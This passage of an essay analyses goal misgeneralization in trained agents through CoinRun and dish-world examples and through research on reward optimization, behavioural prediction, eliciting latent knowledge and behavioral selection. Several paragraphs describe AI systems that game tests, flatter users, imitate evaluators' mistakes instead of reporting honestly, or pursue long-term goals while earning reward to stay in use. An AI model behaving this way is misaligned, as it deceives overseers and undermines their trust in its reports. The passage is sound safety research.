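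Fleig-Goldstein's main example is how people sort objects into groups. The ideal method keeps a probability for every possible grouping, but ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. People differ from the ideal in two systematic ways. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, and if the ideal method gives a grouping a probability of 10%, about 10% of people choose it. Sanborn and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a program that keeps a single, randomly chosen grouping at each stage. Thomas Icard then found in simulations that keeping ten groupings works better than keeping one. He tentatively suggested that people don't do this because a second grouping helps very little. It would be worth keeping only if the burden of doing so were less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction.

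The method should work even better for trained systems, because engineers chose the reward, the training distribution and the network, while psychologists have to infer a person's goals and limits. In the dish world, for example, longer training gradually removed a shortfall, so unfinished training was a large part of the cause.

Fleig-Goldstein also points out two limits. Many different causes can explain the same shortfall, and when behaviour matches the optimum, we learn little about how the system produces it. Similarly, two students who give the same wrong answer in an exam are more likely to have cheated than two who give the same right answer, because there are many ways to arrive at the right one. In CoinRun, the engineer has no shortfall to investigate until the coin moves, and by then the agent may be in use.

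### A criterion without a mechanism

Russell and Subramanian focus first on what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks". They wanted the theory to cover systems that act well without planning or reasoning. This generality is a drawback for goal misgeneralization, because two programs that act identically in training have the same value under the definition, even if only one of them would go for the coin wherever it was placed.

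Training may also fail to find a bounded-optimal program. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, is false in all realistic cases. In their view, a finite sample replaces the objective with a different one rather than only adding noise. They conclude that developers must limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI, but this conclusion depends on further assumptions about what strong optimization does to such systems.

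The assumption they reject is stronger than bounded optimality because it requires the best of all possible functions. An agent that ignores the coin can be optimal in training, so goal misgeneralization doesn't require a training error.

The dish world provides more damaging evidence, because giving the network extra copies of the dish's position biased it towards the dish. The network could ignore the copies, so they hardly changed which behaviours it could produce, and the best program was practically the same with or without them. Yet training found a different program. Bounded optimality accounts for the resources needed to run a program, but how hard the program is to learn can matter more.

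### Whose utility is it?

An agent can be optimal for U without pursuing U. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the corresponding point about reinforcement learning. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would rather get the reward signal without eating pizza than eat pizza without the signal.

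Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and grasping it. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward. Turner argues that the robot has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents may not aim at reward. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek the goal or the reward.

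The argument has limits, some of which Turner states himself. It covers methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, and he had not yet worked out how starting from a pretrained language model would change it. Some algorithms provably find the reward-maximizing policy, but the proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Planning algorithms are a stronger objection. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a critic points out that tree search maximizes reward directly and that systems like AlphaGo combine it with learned habits. The critic expects future AI systems to develop in this direction.

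Turner's criticism applies more to a common reading of bounded optimality than to the definition, since Russell and Subramanian already say that an agent need not represent U. Turner also claims that reward is best understood as a signal that changes the network, not as a measure of how good outcomes are. A designer can use the same number both to judge programs and to train them, but only its role in training can explain which of several equally good programs the designer ends up with.

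### How much behaviour reveals

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies whether an observer can settle the matter by watching the agent closely, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has a causal model of its world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It knows exactly what each action does in training, and the observer sees the same outcomes.

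In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. Across all patients, A works for 60% and B for 40%. Then a second drug puts every patient at that blood pressure level.

The training data show how the 40% who were at that level anyway respond to each treatment, but not how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure changes. If all of the 60% respond only to A, A works for 100% of patients and B for 20%. If they all respond only to B, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The agent could have learned a causal model in which A is better or one in which B is better, and both would fit the training data, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

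In general, let p be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and g the advantage of A among them. The observer can be sure that the agent will choose A only if

pg > 1 − p

With g = 0.5, p must be above two thirds. The condition gets stricter if the agent is limited and ignores small differences between its options. If the agent reliably chooses A only when A beats B by more than 0.1, p must be above 73%.

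The paper also shows that seeing the agent in several environments, or knowing part of the causal structure, narrows the range of choices the agent might make. An observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any action.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent has an unknown proxy goal, Bellot and colleagues show that its behaviour in training puts no limit on its behaviour after the shift. An assumption about the proxy can restore a limit. Suppose that when treatment succeeds in training, the proxy is also satisfied at least 90% of the time. In the agent's view, A could then be worse than B by at most 0.64 after the shift, compared with 0.4 when the goal is known.

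These results limit what anyone can infer from behaviour and general assumptions about rationality. More specific assumptions, such as the fixed object scores that Brown and Young used for their maze agents, could still allow better predictions.

### Training on answers alone

Developers have a similar problem when they train on behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't check. In one example, a system is trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. It could learn to give its own best guess, or to predict what the engineer would say. As long as every label is right, both approaches get full marks. Their answers differ when the code has a subtle flaw that the system detects but the engineer misses.

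Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, but pursuing one is very bad for the other in some new situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may then return one that pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. So no such method is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect.

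The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but not a high probability. It applies only to methods that don't favour one optimal agent over another. Experiments on inductive bias show that real training methods do favour some over others, though not necessarily the honest ones. The theorem is useful in practice because it implies that a remedy has to make training favour honest agents over others that score equally well, for example by giving feedback based on a network's internal activity.

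When the feedback contains mistakes, optimality does predict the outcome. Suppose the engineer mislabels 1% of the training code in a way the system can learn. A system that always gives the correct answer then scores 99%, while one that imitates the engineer scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal under all shifts imitates the evaluator. In this case, training closer to the optimum makes the problem worse.

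Their agents make optimal use of what they know, and a machine with limited computation might not. If imitating the engineer's mistakes took enough extra computation to lower the score by more than one point, the honest program would score higher in the example. If the engineer's judgement were easier to compute than the correct answer, the best program could be one that imitates the engineer, even with perfect labels. So a limit on computation can favour either program, and predicting which one requires knowing how much computation each needs.

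### Selection and priors

The *behavioral selection model*, which AI safety researchers have discussed since 2025, adds assumptions about which motivations training is likely to produce. Researchers using it look at the patterns of computation that drive a system's behaviour and ask which ones lead to actions that help those patterns survive training and influence deployment.

Several kinds of pattern could produce the best-scoring behaviour in training. One might aim at reward itself. Another might have a long-term goal and earn high reward only because this keeps it in use. A third might be a patchwork of habits that scored well, such as flattering users and writing code to fit the given tests. If all three produce that behaviour, they look the same in training. In deployment, a pattern that aims at reward might find new ways to get it, while a patchwork of habits probably wouldn't. So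 seeing a model cheat on tests isn't enough to tell which pattern is responsible.

Selection can't separate patterns that score equally well, so a forecast also needs a *prior*, an estimate of how likely training is to produce each pattern in the first place. A simple version of the calculation is

odds after training = prior odds × relative success in training

Suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 that a CoinRun agent will learn to run right rather than fetch the coin, and that each round of training multiplies a pattern's weight by its average score. If the coin is always next to the wall, both patterns succeed equally and the odds stay at 100 to 1. If 2% of levels place the coin at random, the agent that runs right averages 9.91 points, while the one that fetches the coin averages 10. The odds then fall to about 40 to 1 after 100 rounds and to about 1 to 1 after 500. After 1,000 rounds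 they are about 84 to 1 in favour of fetching the coin.

The numbers are only illustrative, because gradient descent doesn't multiply weights in this way. But they show how a loss of less than 1% can eventually correct a goal, and why the correction can take a long time. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% random coins and the gradual improvement in the dish world both fit this pattern.

### CoinRun before the coin moves

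If an engineer trains a CoinRun agent only on levels where the coin is next to the wall, the approaches differ in how much they help her predict what it will do when the coin is somewhere else.

| Approach | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Bounded optimality, if tracking the coin costs nothing | None, because running right and fetching the coin tie |
| Bounded optimality, if tracking the coin lowers the score | The agent runs past the coin |
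| Fleig-Goldstein's comparison with the optimum | None, because the agent already matches the optimum |
| Turner's account of reward | The agent follows whatever training strengthened, which could be running right or approaching coins |
| Bellot and colleagues' bounds | None, because training contained no coins in other places |
| Friedl and colleagues' general result | The wrong goal is possible, but its probability is unknown |
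| Behavioral selection with a prior for simple goals | The agent probably runs past the coin |

(Bellot and colleagues study single decisions, so their row treats the whole level as one choice between the coin and the wall.)

The two definite forecasts are right, since the agents generally did run past the coin. But each depends on a quantity the engineer would have had to guess. Agents trained with randomly placed coins learned to fetch them, so the network could track the coin, but this doesn't show whether tracking it would have lowered the score. "Go to the end" seems simpler than "find the coin wherever it is", though someone who didn't know the result could equally argue that a coin is a simple thing to look for.

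Simplicity also depends on how the network receives its input, as the agents that detected a yellow line mainly through one colour channel showed.

Bounded optimality is most useful when the training score separates the candidate programs, because it then predicts which one should win and how large the difference in score must be. When the programs tie, it can show that goal misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is. An engineer who reports only that her agent is close to optimal leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the training score separates it from other programs.

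### Two repairs

Widening the class of environments can give a definite forecast. If the coin appears in random places often enough that sL is larger than c, the best program fetches it. This approach relies on the designer thinking to move the coin, the reward being right in the new levels, and training coming close enough to the optimum. Widening the class also produces a different agent, so the forecast doesn't apply to one already trained on the narrower class.

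To predict an existing agent's behavior, researchers can add a prior over the programs that tie on the training distribution. They could estimate it by sampling small networks, as Mingard and colleagues did, or from the preferences of other agents with known training histories, as Brown and Young did. Either method assumes that the measured bias carries over to the new network and task. The prior also has to be fixed before anyone sees the result, because a flexible enough notion of simplicity can explain any outcome.

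An error in the prior distorts the forecast far more when no training levels distinguish the two goals. In the example with 2% random coins, if the prior odds were 10,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the two goals would become equally likely after about 1,000 rounds instead of about 500. If the coin were always next to the wall, the hundredfold error would remain in the forecast however long training lasted.

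Both repairs also assume that a system's motivations stop changing when training ends. The behavioral selection model mostly leaves out the effects of a system's reasoning about its own goals. It also leaves out what systems may pick up from one another once they have lasting memory and keep learning during deployment.
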